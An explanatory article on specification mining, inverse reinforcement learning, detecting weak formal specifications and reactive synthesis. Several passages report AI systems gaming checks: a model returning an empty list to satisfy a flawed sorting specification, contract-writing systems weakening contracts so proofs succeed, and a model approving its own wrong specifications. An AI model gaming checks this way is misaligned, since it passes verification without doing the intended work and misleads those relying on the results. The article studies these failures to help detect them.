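5. Learn a *probabilistic automaton* from the scenarios. This is a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow stands for a call and has a weight that reflects how often it occurs.
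6. Delete the arrows that a scenario is unlikely to use. The remaining diagram is the specification.

In step 6, the miner decides which arrows to delete by calculating the probability that a scenario passes along each one. Deleting the arrows with the lowest counts could remove some that every scenario uses. For example, a program may enter a loop once and go round it thousands of times, so the arrow into the loop has a low count even though every scenario passes along it.

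Ammons and colleagues explain that a miner given unlabelled traces, some correct and some not, has no basis for choosing a definition of "correct", because the same traces could occur under any definition. They therefore relied on frequency, assuming that correct scenarios are common and incorrect ones rare. *Specification Mining*, a web page about the project, describes this as taking a "vote".

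The vote failed in their own experiment on programs for X11, a system for displaying windows. The X11 manual requires a program that claims control of the copy-and-paste mechanism to pass on the time of the event that prompted the claim. When they trained the miner on all the programs, it didn't find this rule, because there were few traces and several broke it.

An expert then started with a specification mined from one program and checked the other programs against it one at a time. When a program failed, the expert either widened the specification or rejected the trace. Of the 15 programs checked, four passed. Six failed because the specification was still too narrow, and two because they had bugs. The other three broke the rule harmlessly because they used the mechanism for a different purpose. The checker could not distinguish these three causes of failure, so someone who knew the manual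 had to. The final specification closely matched the manual's rule.

### Bugs as deviant behaviour

*Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) mined rules from the source code of Linux and OpenBSD without running it. The method looked for what each piece of code implies about its programmer's beliefs.

Sometimes two of these beliefs contradict each other. One Linux driver checks whether a pointer is null, meaning that it points to nothing. If it is, the driver prints an error message that includes data from the place the pointer points to. Reading that data assumes that the pointer isn't null, which the check has just ruled out, so the code must be wrong, whatever the programmer intended.

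Other beliefs are less certain. If a call to one function is followed by a call to another, the programmer may have believed that the two belong together, or it may be a coincidence. For these cases, Engler and colleagues assume that every possible rule of a given form holds, count how often the code follows each one, and compute

$$z = \frac{e/n - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of places where the rule applies, $e$ is the number that follow it, and $p_0$ is the expected rate, usually 0.9. If 95 of 100 uses follow the rule, then

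$$z = \frac{0.95 - 0.9}{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/100}} = \frac{0.05}{0.03} \approx 1.67.$$

If 19 of 20 uses follow the rule, the rate is the same but there is less evidence, and $z$ is only 0.75. If 999 of 1,000 follow it, $z$ is 10.4. Violations of the highest-scoring rules go at the top of a list, and a person checks them in order until there are too many false alarms.

One checker looked for places where code used a function's result without first checking that the function had succeeded. It found 195 bugs, with 37 false alarms. In 116 of the bugs, the researchers hadn't previously known that the function could fail.

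The method assumes that "programmers are usually right", as Engler and colleagues put it. It also works best when their mistakes are independent, but programmers copy code. One had pasted the same memory error into seven places. If 95 of 100 uses followed the rule and someone pasted a violation into seven more places, the rule would hold in 95 of 107. Its score would drop from 1.67 to −0.42, and all 12 violations would move down the list.

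A deviation can also point to the wrong piece of code. When a certain Linux function fails, it returns an error code encoded as a pointer instead of a null pointer. The checker flagged a caller for not testing for null, although that caller was using the correct test. It did so only because another caller did test for null, a serious mistake that could lead the system to overwrite its own memory. The researchers would have missed this bug if the false alarm hadn't puzzled them.

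### The strongest and weakest specifications

Daikon and the trace miner learn only from the runs they observe. *LOUD* (Park, Peng and D'Antoni, 2025) instead derives properties from the program's definition and checks them on every input up to a fixed size. The user supplies the program and a small language for stating properties, and the system looks for two kinds of property.

A *consequence* is a property that is true of everything the program does. A consequence is *strongest* if no stricter property in the language is also a consequence. An *implicant* is a condition that guarantees the program can behave in a certain way, and the *weakest* implicants are the least demanding ones.

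One of their examples is a function that assigns each item $x$ to one of $M$ slots by computing $ax \bmod M$, the remainder when $ax$ is divided by $M$. One pair of strongest consequences bounds the result between 0 and $M-1$. Some slots may still go unused. If $a = 2$ and $M = 4$, the only possible results are 0 and 2. One of the weakest implicants guarantees that every slot is reachable if $M$ is prime and $a$ is a nonzero number smaller than $M$. With $a = 2$ and $M = 5$, for example, the items 0 to 4 go to slots 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3.

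Implicants are especially useful for programs that make random choices. A shuffling function returns the same items in some order, but a sorting function does too, so the specification for shuffling must also require that every order be possible.

The search for consequences is a counterexample loop that proposes properties instead of programs. If the program can do something the property forbids, the property is false, and the loop records that behaviour as a positive example. If the property is true, the loop searches for a stricter one that still allows every positive example. When it proves that no stricter true property exists, it has found a strongest consequence. The system can only handle inputs, loops and recursion up to a fixed bound because it is built on Sketch.

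LOUD removes the error that comes from observing too few runs, but a strongest consequence also captures any bug in the code more closely than weaker properties do. Suppose a programmer who wanted the maximum of $x$ and $y$ had written $|x| + |y|$, and the language can compare the result with $x$, $y$ and 0. The mined specification would require the result to be non-negative, because $|x| + |y|$ is never negative. The corrected program would violate this specification, since the maximum of −1 and −2 is −1. The weaker properties that the result is at least $x$ and at least $y$ are true of both programs.

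### Language models as miners

Language models can write specifications that fit no template, and they contain a good deal of information about what programmers usually want. Some systems give the model the code, while others give it only a description of what the code should do.

*Enhancing LLM-based Specification Generation via Program Slicing and Logical Deletion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLD-Spec, a system that uses a language model to generate specifications from code. It divides each function into slices, each containing the statements that affect a particular variable. The model proposes properties for each slice and discards those it classifies as inconsistent with the code, and a verifier checks the rest. SLD-Spec succeeded on 37 of 51 simple programs and 10 of 11 with more complicated control flow.

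The model does the first round of filtering because earlier systems ran the verifier too soon and discarded true properties. In one example, a loop counter never goes below zero as long as the function's input isn't negative. The system had not yet written down that condition, so the verifier could not prove the property and rejected it. Successful verification shows only that the specification agrees with the code.

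*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) describes SpecCoder, which trains models to insert checks at points inside a program. Before this training, the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.63 for writing checks that hold when a correct program runs, but only 0.26 for writing checks that fail when the program contains a bug. Some checks from models without this training can never fail, such as a check that a list's length is at least 0.

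To build the training data, Le-Anh and colleagues took human-written solutions to programming problems, each of which had passed more than 30 tests, and had a model introduce one-line mistakes. They kept checks that held for the original solution and caught enough of the mistakes. Across three model sizes, training improved the first score by up to 56% and the second by up to 358%, relative to each model's starting score. Because the tests determine which solutions count as correct before training begins, any bug they miss is treated as correct behaviour.

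A model that sees only a description can't copy a bug from the code. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked 24 models to turn descriptions of 40 programs into *preconditions*, which state what inputs a program should accept, and *postconditions*, which state what its output should be. No model got all 40 right, and the models did better on preconditions than on postconditions. Some wrong answers passed the researchers' hand-written tests and failed only on automatically generated ones.

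*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. The study gave models 303 C functions, with the intended behaviour stated either in English or formally, and the models had to add whatever else the verifier VeriFast needed for a proof. The models succeeded for 31.4% of the functions, and 94% of the errors analysed came from not knowing how this kind of verifier works. The models preserved the behaviour of the code in 91% of cases. In the other cases, a proof would apply to a different program from the one the user supplied.

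### Inferring a person's goals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to people by inferring a reward function that would explain someone's observed behaviour. It needs only that behaviour, whereas inverse reward design starts from a reward that someone has written. An AI system given the reward function could pursue the person's goals in new situations, or more skilfully than the person does, which imitation alone would not allow.

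Most versions of the method assume that people act optimally, or nearly so. A common choice is the kind of exponential model that inverse reward design applies to the designer:

$$\Pr(\text{action } a) \;\propto\; e^{\beta\, Q(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is how much reward the person can expect after taking action $a$, and $\beta$ again stands for skill. If someone chooses A over B 95 times out of 100, the method infers that they prefer A and treats the other five choices as slips.

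Like the scoring of Linux rules, this approach treats common behaviour as the norm and rare behaviour as error, and it fails in a similar way. A smoker who wants to quit but accepts 95 of 100 cigarettes offered would appear to strongly prefer smoking. Researchers have built models of particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examined whether a method could infer someone's biases and preferences together, without being given a description of either.

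They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observed behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward still fits, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations, as some synthesizers prefer short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair $(p, R)$ that explains the behaviour must be about as complex as the behaviour itself, since anyone can recover $\pi$ by applying $p$ to $R$. But three absurd explanations are hardly more complex than that minimum:

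- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces $\pi$ regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always chooses the worst action available.

A sensible explanation has to distinguish the person's mistakes from their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes extra information, which makes the sensible explanation more complex than the absurd ones. Reversing both its reward and its planner also produces an explanation of similar complexity that fits the same behaviour. In the reversed explanation, the person has the opposite preferences and usually acts against them, satisfying them only in the choices that the sensible explanation counts as mistakes.

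They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and that no observation of behaviour can supply these assumptions. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is can establish what ought to be.

### Replies to the argument

Some critics reply that the same argument would wrongly rule out relying on simplicity in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by natural laws and initial conditions. A "law" that lists everything that happens would also fit, and would be hardly more complex than the history. Yet simplicity remains a good guide in physics, presumably because the shortest description of the history uses the real laws. If the shortest description of someone's behaviour likewise uses their real preferences and biases, the sensible explanation is about as simple as the absurd ones.

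But the shortest way to predict behaviour may not involve a reward, because the brain may contain nothing like a single reward that it tries to maximize. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up to the paper, stresses that predicting people is a different task from working out what they want so that we can provide it.

Even if the critics are right about the shortest description, they still have to rule out the explanation that reverses both the reward and the planner. Reversing them makes the description slightly longer, and a simplicity prior may halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit. With such a prior, ten extra bits would make the reversed version about a thousand times less likely. However, the number of extra bits depends on the programming language. A language designed to describe penalties and how to minimize them could make the reversed version shorter,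 and it would be strange if someone's preferences depended on the choice of language.

*Normative assumptions need not be complex*, also a follow-up, accepts the argument but considers its consequences manageable, because a simple assumption can identify a complicated reward. One candidate is that people are usually right when they say they made a mistake. This would correctly classify the smoker who regrets each cigarette. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they already share such assumptions. But someone has to choose which assumptions to build in. What people say about their mistakes is itself behaviour, and the decision to believe them doesn't follow from it.

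### Does the argument apply to programs?

The argument also applies to specification mining if we replace the person's behaviour with the program's, the reward with the intended specification, and the planner with the error-prone programmers. Any specification then fits any program if we assume the right bugs. Ammons and colleagues found essentially the same thing in 2002, when they showed that unlabelled traces provide no basis for deciding which traces are correct.

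Here too, preferring the simplest description does not distinguish bugs from permitted exceptions. Suppose 95 of 100 uses of a function check its result and five don't. A full description of the code has to identify which five, which takes about 26 bits because there are about 75 million possibilities. It takes the same number of bits whether the five are labelled bugs or permitted exceptions.

The classic miners therefore depend on normative assumptions too. Treating Daikon's output as a specification means assuming that the program did nothing wrong in any run, which is like assuming that a person never makes a mistake. Using the other two methods requires assuming that the majority is right.

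Specification miners nevertheless have several advantages over an observer of human behaviour. Almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash or use memory it has already freed, and Engler and colleagues needed to assume little more than that to look for contradictions in code. Programmers also signal their intentions to one another, for example by naming functions "lock" and "unlock", and the same researchers used such names to pick out likely rules. Developers can usually tell whether a suspected bug is real, too. Engler and colleagues sent almost all of theirs to the systems' maintainers, who fixed many of them. A mistaken rule there meant that someone had to spend time dismissing a false alarm, whereas an AI system that acts on a mistaken reward may do harm before anyone has reviewed it.

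## Finding out whether a formal specification is too weak

A formal specification can be too strong or too weak, whether a person wrote it, a language model generated it or a tool mined it from old code. If it is too strong, correct programs fail to verify and someone investigates. If it is *weak*, meaning that some unwanted program satisfies it, the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

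Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications to test *vericoding*, in which a language model receives a formal specification and must write both a program and a machine-checked proof. One task, which came from an earlier benchmark called CLEVER, was meant to produce a function that sorts a list of integers and removes duplicates. For an input list $\ell$ and a result $r$, it requires that $r$ be sorted and that

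$$\forall x:\quad x \in r \iff \big(x \in \ell \;\wedge\; \mathrm{count}(x, r) = 1\big).$$

A model answered with a program that returns the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof. No $x$ is in the empty list, so the left side is always false. The count of every $x$ in it is 0, not 1, so the right side is always false too. The two sides therefore agree for every $x$, and an empty list counts as sorted.

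The formula has the count in the wrong place. The specification's author presumably wanted every value in the input to appear in the result exactly once. But a program can also make the two sides agree by leaving $x$ out, since the count of $x$ is then 0. The formula therefore requires only that the result contain no duplicates and no values from outside the input. For the input [5, 3, 5], it allows [], [3], [5] and [3, 5]. An input with $k$ different values has $2^k$ acceptable results, and the user wants only one of them.

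The repair is to separate the two requirements:

$$\forall x:\; x \in r \iff x \in \ell, \qquad \forall x \in r:\; \mathrm{count}(x, r) = 1, \qquad r \text{ is sorted}.$$

For the input [5, 3, 5], only one result now satisfies all three clauses:

| Result | Same values as the input | Each value once | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | No | Yes | Yes |
| [3] | No | Yes | Yes |
| [5] | No | Yes | Yes |
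| [5, 3] | Yes | Yes | No |
| [3, 5, 5] | Yes | No | Yes |
| [3, 5] | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A hasty repair might require a count of 1 for every integer $x$, instead of only for every $x$ in the result. No program could satisfy this requirement, because the result would have to contain every integer.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successful solutions for each combination of language and source, at most about 125 in total, to find out how common such problems were. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from one formal language into another. In one case, the original specification used functions without defining them. The model that translated it gave those functions dummy values and wrote an input check that always succeeds.

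These percentages don't describe the whole benchmark. The sample gives a source with 58 tasks the same weight as one with several hundred. It also includes only tasks that a model solved, so weak specifications are probably overrepresented because they are easier to satisfy.

Bursuc and colleagues looked for cheating, such as switching off the proof checker or rewriting the specification, and blocked both. But they describe the trivial answers to weak specifications as correct. The tasks were still valid, though different from what their authors intended, and the models usually had no English description from which to work out the difference.

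### Does every part of the specification matter?

The oldest check for weakness comes from *model checking*, in which a tool examines every possible run of a hardware or software design to see whether the design satisfies a formula. A design can satisfy "every request leads to a grant" because it never receives a request. Beer and colleagues called this *vacuity* and in 2001 showed how to detect it efficiently. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), they define a formula as vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with any other formula never changes whether the design satisfies the whole formula.

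A tool can't try every replacement, but it only needs to try the most demanding one. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, says how to choose it for a part that occurs once. The tool replaces the part with "false" if it is under an even number of negations and with "true" if it is under an odd number. The condition of an "if" counts as negated. Replacing "grant" with "false" turns the example into "there is never a request". Replacing "request" with "true" turns it into "at every moment, a grant is still to come". If the design satisfies either version, the replaced part doesn't affect whether the design satisfies the original formula.

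Finkbeiner's arbiter, which ignores requests and grants access to each client in turn, satisfies the second version, so the vacuity check would report that requests play no role. Such a result may or may not indicate a mistake. Purandare and Somenzi write in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that vacuity often signals a fault in the design, its environment or the formula. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues write in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't consider every case a problem, and that some versions of the check take a long time to produce results engineers don't care about.

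The check catches a program that always returns the empty list. When the result is empty, every count is 0, so the right side of the formula is false whatever replaces "$x \in \ell$". The tool would report that the program satisfies the specification regardless of the input. But a program that returns only the smallest value, such as [3] for [5, 3, 5], would pass the check even though it is wrong, because every part of the formula then matters.

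In synthesis there is no program yet, so Fisman and colleagues define *inherent vacuity* for a specification alone. Their example requires an eventual grant if the system is busy, and also if it isn't. Whether the system is busy makes no difference, which suggests that the specification's author meant something else. They prove that finding such cases is no harder than the most basic checks, such as whether any system can satisfy the specification. The flawed sorting specification would pass this test, though, because each of its parts rules out some outputs. For the input [5, 3, 5], the parts exclude [7], [3, 3] and [5, 3].

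Cruder tests for vacuity find even less. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied *contracts* that language models had written for functions in the programming language Rust. Each contract consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The study checked for preconditions that no input meets and postconditions that every output meets, and found them in only 104 of the 7,081 contracts for which the verifier Verus had accepted a proof. Testing the same contracts on particular inputs and outputs exposed problems in 1,672.

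Commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuity. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, reports that no similar test exists for the hand-written checks that decide whether an agent has finished its work. A check that never constrains anything can therefore go unnoticed. The paper describes an automatic test for this as the most promising idea to borrow from formal methods, but doesn't implement one.

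### Known good and bad outputs

A specification can be tested much like a program. Given an input and an output, it should accept the pair if the output is right and reject it if not. Only wrong outputs can expose a weak specification, because even one that accepts everything will accept every right output. For the sorting task, testing the input [5, 3, 5] with the output [] would have exposed the weakness.

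*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of test. It illustrates them with a function that returns the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Test | Example | A specification that fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a valid input | The list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Requires each number to be larger than the last |
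| Reject an invalid input | The list [3, 2, 3] | Checks only the length of the list |
| Accept a correct output | −1 when searching the first list for 24 | Always requires a position in the list |
| Reject a wrong output | 3 when searching the first list for 20 | Accepts any position that holds the number |

The first and last of these faulty specifications allow unwanted programs. If the precondition excludes lists with repeated numbers, a verified program may do anything when given such a list.

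Agarwal and colleagues took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where contestants can "hack" one another's solutions by finding inputs that break them. Each hack provides either an invalid input or a valid one with the attacked program's output, which is often wrong. Verus specifications are logical formulas that a computer can't normally run, so the researchers extended a tool that translates them into ordinary code. Models wrote a specification for each problem, given three sample tests that it should accept. The table shows how many of their specifications passed the full set of hidden tests.

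| Model | Accepted everything valid | Also rejected everything invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Without the bad cases, GPT-5.3-Codex would have looked almost as good as Gemini. In a set of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification, it wrote a correct Python program for 153, so its failures did not come mainly from an inability to solve the problems. It was also an unreliable judge of its own work, approving 49 of 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong.

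To measure how much such tests miss, Wang and colleagues took correct contracts and changed one side of each. Their tests caught 334 of 415 weakened postconditions, or about 80%. The tests miss a change if none of them depends on it. In one task, they deleted the requirement that a number be positive, but every invalid input in the tests also broke another requirement, so the contract still rejected them all. They advise giving each invalid input a different fault. The 80% rate comes from small artificial edits and may not hold for the mistakes models make naturally.

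### Making the contract predict the answer

Good outputs can expose a weak specification if the verifier has to derive them from it. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo et al., 2026) used this approach with Dafny, a programming language that has its own verifier. When Dafny checks a test that calls a function, it uses only the function's contract, not its code. A test that expects [3, 5] for the input [5, 3, 5] therefore passes only if the contract rules out every other result. The flawed sorting specification would fail this test because it also allows the empty list.

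The researchers gave language models 110 programs with descriptions and tests, and asked them to write the contracts and anything else Dafny needed for a proof. One program searched a list for a number and returned either a position where it found the number or −1. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a contract that defined the meaning of −1 and of results of 0 or more but allowed other negative numbers, so a program that always returned −2 would have satisfied it. Dafny verified the real program against this contract, but every test failed.

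Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, excluding syntax errors and time-outs. In seven of them, a verifier without tests would have accepted the program, and only the tests revealed that the postcondition was weak or missing.

In another attempt at the same task, Claude's contract required the *first* matching position, although the description allowed any. Ordinary tests can't catch this, so the researchers added tests that should fail. For example, if a list contains the number at positions 0 and 3, Dafny should not be able to prove that the answer is 0.

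With the two best models working together, 98.2% of the programs verified within eight attempts. The researchers compared the final contracts by hand with those of experts, and 106 of 110 were logically equivalent. The other four had a postcondition that was too strong or a precondition that was too permissive. Claude corrected all four after tests of the second kind exposed the errors.

These results are much better than those for the contest problems, but the programs were simpler and the models had access to the code and the tests. A practical drawback of the method is that a failed test may only mean that Dafny lacks a hint it needs for the proof. More than half the programs needed extra hints, often in the tests, before Dafny could complete its proofs.

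### Changing the program

Another check is to keep the specification fixed and deliberately damage the program. If a damaged version, or *mutant*, still satisfies the specification, the specification may not cover whatever the damage affected. For example, a correct sort-and-deduplicate program could be changed to drop the last number. The flawed specification still accepts this mutant, while the repaired one rejects it because a value from the input is missing.

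Some mutants survive even when the specification is strong enough. The edit may not change what the program does, or it may produce another acceptable answer, such as the last matching position instead of the first. The check also can't reveal a requirement missing from both the program and the specification, because no code implements that requirement and so no edit can break it.

A mutant may also fail verification only because the old proof no longer fits the edited code. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, avoided this problem by running the mutants instead of verifying them. They treated any output that differed from the original program's as a known bad output, and collected ten for each of 164 small Python problems. Six models wrote specifications for these problems in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

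The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced specifications that passed every test for 46 problems, or 28%. Surprisingly, for all six models, every specification that accepted all the good cases also rejected all the bad ones. Yang and colleagues infer that a specification which accepts many good cases is usually precise enough to reject wrong answers.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A specification that accepts everything would pass any number of tests with correct outputs. The check for incorrect outputs also began by using a model to predict whether the specification accepted the output, and stopped if the prediction was no. A wrong prediction could therefore have hidden a weak specification. On the contest problems, where a computer ran the specifications directly, tests with incorrect outputs lowered every leading model's score.

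The 28% is also hard to interpret because a specification passed a good case only if a model could *prove* that it accepted the output. When Yang and colleagues tried this with 164 specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, the best model could prove all the good cases for only 50. Much of the difficulty was therefore in the proofs, and a correct specification could easily fail. Yang and colleagues consider successful proofs reliable evidence but failed ones ambiguous.

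### Proving that there is only one answer

The previous two checks depend on someone choosing good tests or mutants. A solver can look for weakness directly by trying to prove that the specification never allows two different outputs for the same input:

$$\forall x, y, y':\quad \mathrm{Spec}(x, y) \wedge \mathrm{Spec}(x, y') \;\Rightarrow\; y = y'.$$

For the flawed sorting specification, the proof fails and the solver can return a counterexample, such as the input [5, 3, 5] with the outputs [] and [3, 5]. The repaired specification passes, because two sorted lists with the same values and no repeats must be identical. This check finds every place where a specification leaves the output open, without needing tests, a reference program or a second specification.

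The check doesn't establish that the one permitted output is the right one. Lahiri's request to "remove duplicates" has two readings, and a precise formula for either would pass. A contradictory specification, such as the hasty repair that required every integer to appear in the result, also passes because it allows no outputs. So we also need to prove that every valid input has at least one acceptable output. A verified program that always finishes is enough to prove this.

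Many good specifications should allow several answers. A search may return any matching position, and a shuffle should be able to return any order. Fisman and colleagues describe a trade-off between abstraction and detail in specifications, and note that checks which expect a specification to determine the exact behaviour favour detail. A less rigid check would have the specification's writer state which differences between answers are harmless and prove that the specification allows no others. For the search, two positions would count as equivalent if both hold the number being searched for.

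### Comparing two specifications

If two people write specifications for the same task separately, they may not forget the same things. A verifier can then look for differences on every input. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the precondition and postcondition of one contract, and $P_0$ and $Q_0$ those of a reference contract. If

$$P_0 \Rightarrow P \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q \Rightarrow Q_0,$$

any program that meets the first contract also meets the reference. If the reverse implications hold too, the contracts are equivalent.

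One contract in *VerusEval* was for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection. It required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract would have accepted [9]. The second implication fails because the reference requires the result to be in the collection.

Wang and colleagues compared the 7,081 accepted contracts with references in this way, tested them on particular cases, and looked for trivial conditions. Only 42.3% passed all three checks. The tests on particular cases rejected 23.6%. Of the contracts that passed every available case, 63.2% were provably equivalent to their references.

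The rest were not necessarily wrong, because some of the proofs may have been too hard. Of the contracts that at least one check flagged, 55% were flagged only because a proof failed. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, so current models may well do better.

A more lasting result is that proof success rates can mislead developers who are comparing systems. AutoVerus and StarVerus both used GPT-4o in the study, and AutoVerus got more of its output past the verifier, 77.0% against 73.4%. But among the contracts that Wang and colleagues could assess, 12.6% of those from AutoVerus had a postcondition that was provably true of every output, compared with 0.4% of those from StarVerus. A system that writes both the contract and the proof can make the proof easier by writing a weaker contract. A developer who selected systems by how often their proofs succeeded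 would favour this behaviour, much as a faulty reward does in training.

The comparison also exposed errors in the references. In 42.5% of the flagged cases, Verus could prove that the model's contract was at least as strict as the reference but could not prove the reverse. Wang and colleagues used such patterns, along with checks for triviality, to select 61 of the 762 references for review, and found likely defects in 36. Because they selected references that looked suspicious, this result is weak evidence about the other 701.

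One reference specification, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, didn't require the result to be in the array. The same kind of omission allowed $|x|+|y|$ as the maximum of two numbers. Eleven contracts from five models all included the missing requirement. Once the researchers added it to the reference, ten of the eleven were provably equivalent to the corrected version.

However, all five models wrote contracts for the same existing code, so a bug in that code could have led them all to the same wrong requirement. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend adopting a shared requirement only if the task calls for it.

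### Where the checking can stop

Tests need someone to say which outputs are right, mutation treats the existing program as correct, and a comparison needs a reference that may itself be wrong. In *VerusEval*, the reference contracts also helped label the test cases, so an error in a reference could distort both the tests and the comparison in the same way. Seventeen contracts were equivalent to their references only because both were trivial.

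This regress can end because finding a fault in a specification takes much less information than a complete specification contains. Someone who sees that a sorting specification allows the output [] for the input [5, 3, 5] can reject it without being able to write a better one. The uniqueness check can supply such cases automatically, and the user only has to choose between two outputs, as with a synthesizer's distinguishing questions. The check then ends with a person's judgement of an example, which can be wrong but doesn't need a formula to support it.

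Sometimes a specification can be checked against an outside authority. On Codeforces, an answer counts if the site's own checker accepts it, so a specification that agrees with the checker is right by the rules of the contest. Even there, Agarwal and colleagues could test only finitely many cases, and they describe their measure as an approximation. Most software has no such authority, so its developers have to rely on several sources that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, such as a customer's examples, an older program and a contract written by someone who has seen neither.

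A specification that passes all these checks can still be too weak, because its language may be unable to express some requirements. Three of the 36 defective references in *VerusEval* lacked properties that a Verus contract cannot express. Yang and colleagues deliberately specify only the relation between input and output, leaving out matters such as memory use, so a specification of this kind could not require a program to erase its copy of a password.

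## Controllers that meet their guarantees by breaking the assumptions

*Reactive synthesis*, the modern form of the problem Church posed in 1957, builds programs that run indefinitely, such as lift controllers, device drivers and the software that steers a robot. These programs are called controllers. A controller continually exchanges signals with its *environment*, which is everything outside it, including people and other machines.

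Hardly any controller can do its job in every environment. A robot can't deliver parcels through a door that never opens, for example. Designers therefore write specifications of the form

$$A \rightarrow G,$$

which means that if the environment meets the assumptions $A$, the controller must meet the guarantees $G$. This allows a kind of specification gap that a sorting function doesn't have, because a controller acts on its environment and may be able to make $A$ false.

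Designers usually write $A$ and $G$ in *linear temporal logic*, which adds time to ordinary logic. The formula $\Box p$ means that $p$ is true at every step from now on, and $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ is true now or at some later step. The combination $\Box\Diamond p$ means that $p$ is true infinitely often.

"Never hit a wall" is a *safety* property. A robot that violates it does so at a particular step. "Eventually deliver the parcel" is a *liveness* property, which no particular step can violate because the robot might still deliver the parcel later.

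### A robot that blocks the door

Suppose a robot has to keep delivering parcels to a room, provided that people keep opening the door:

$$\Box\Diamond\,\text{open} \rightarrow \Box\Diamond\,\text{deliver}.$$

At each step, the environment opens the door or leaves it shut, and then the robot acts. If the robot is standing clear when the door opens, it can go in, deliver a parcel and come out. If it parks against the door, the environment cannot open it.

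| What happens | Door opens infinitely often | Robot delivers infinitely often | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stands clear and delivers whenever the door opens | Yes | Yes | True |
| Robot stands clear, but the door eventually stays shut | No | No | True |
| Robot stands clear, but eventually ignores the open door | Yes | No | False |
| Robot parks against the door forever | No | No | True |

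The designer wants a robot that stays clear of the door and delivers whenever it can. But a robot that parks against the door at the first step and stays there also satisfies the formula, whatever the environment does. The door then opens at most once, so the assumption is false and the formula requires no deliveries.

Both controllers are correct, and nothing in the formula favours the one the designer wants. A vacuity check would flag the parked robot, which still satisfies the formula if "false" replaces "deliver". But the check can only be run on a finished controller, and it doesn't produce a better one.

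The usual algorithm doesn't favour the intended controller either. Synthesis from full temporal logic can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so many tools use a restricted form called *GR(1)*, in which every liveness requirement says that something happens infinitely often. GR(1) synthesis takes time at most quadratic in the number of states, although each yes-or-no variable doubles that number. The standard algorithm ranks states by how close the controller is to winning. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) points out that it can give the same rank to a state from which the controller can force its goal and a state from which it can only keep an assumption false.

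### Robots that did this

Maoz and Ringert (2016) describe a real robot that did this while carrying cargo between stations, in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*. They assumed that driving forward would eventually take the forklift off a station, and that its station sensor would not change while it stood still. In some cases the forklift drove forward, was still on the station one step later, and stopped forever. Under the second assumption it could then never leave the station, which made the first assumption false.

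They found the cause by having their tool label each of the controller's moves with its purpose, such as working towards a guarantee or preventing the environment from meeting an assumption. That controller had only 80 states, but the final versions had around 3,000, too many to inspect by hand.

One repair is to write an exception into the assumption. In the final forklift specification, a loaded forklift that drives forward will eventually find a station *unless it stops or reverses*. The same repair works for the door:

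$$\Box\Diamond(\text{open} \vee \text{blocked}) \rightarrow \Box\Diamond\,\text{deliver}.$$

Parking against the door now makes the assumption true, so a robot that parks there violates the specification. This change makes synthesis barely harder, but the designer has to think of every way the robot can interfere.

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated delivery robot whose actions sometimes fail. The specification assumed that an unfinished action would eventually succeed, but an action can succeed only if the robot tries it again. The synthesized controller stopped trying to move and instead repeated another action, placing an item, forever. The move stayed unfinished, which made the assumption false, and the robot never completed its delivery.

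A synthesizer can test whether a specification allows this by replacing the controller's guarantees with an impossible goal and checking whether a controller can still win. A controller can win this version only by making the assumptions false. *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) calls a specification that allows this *non-well-separated*. The original door specification is non-well-separated because the parked robot wins even with an impossible goal.

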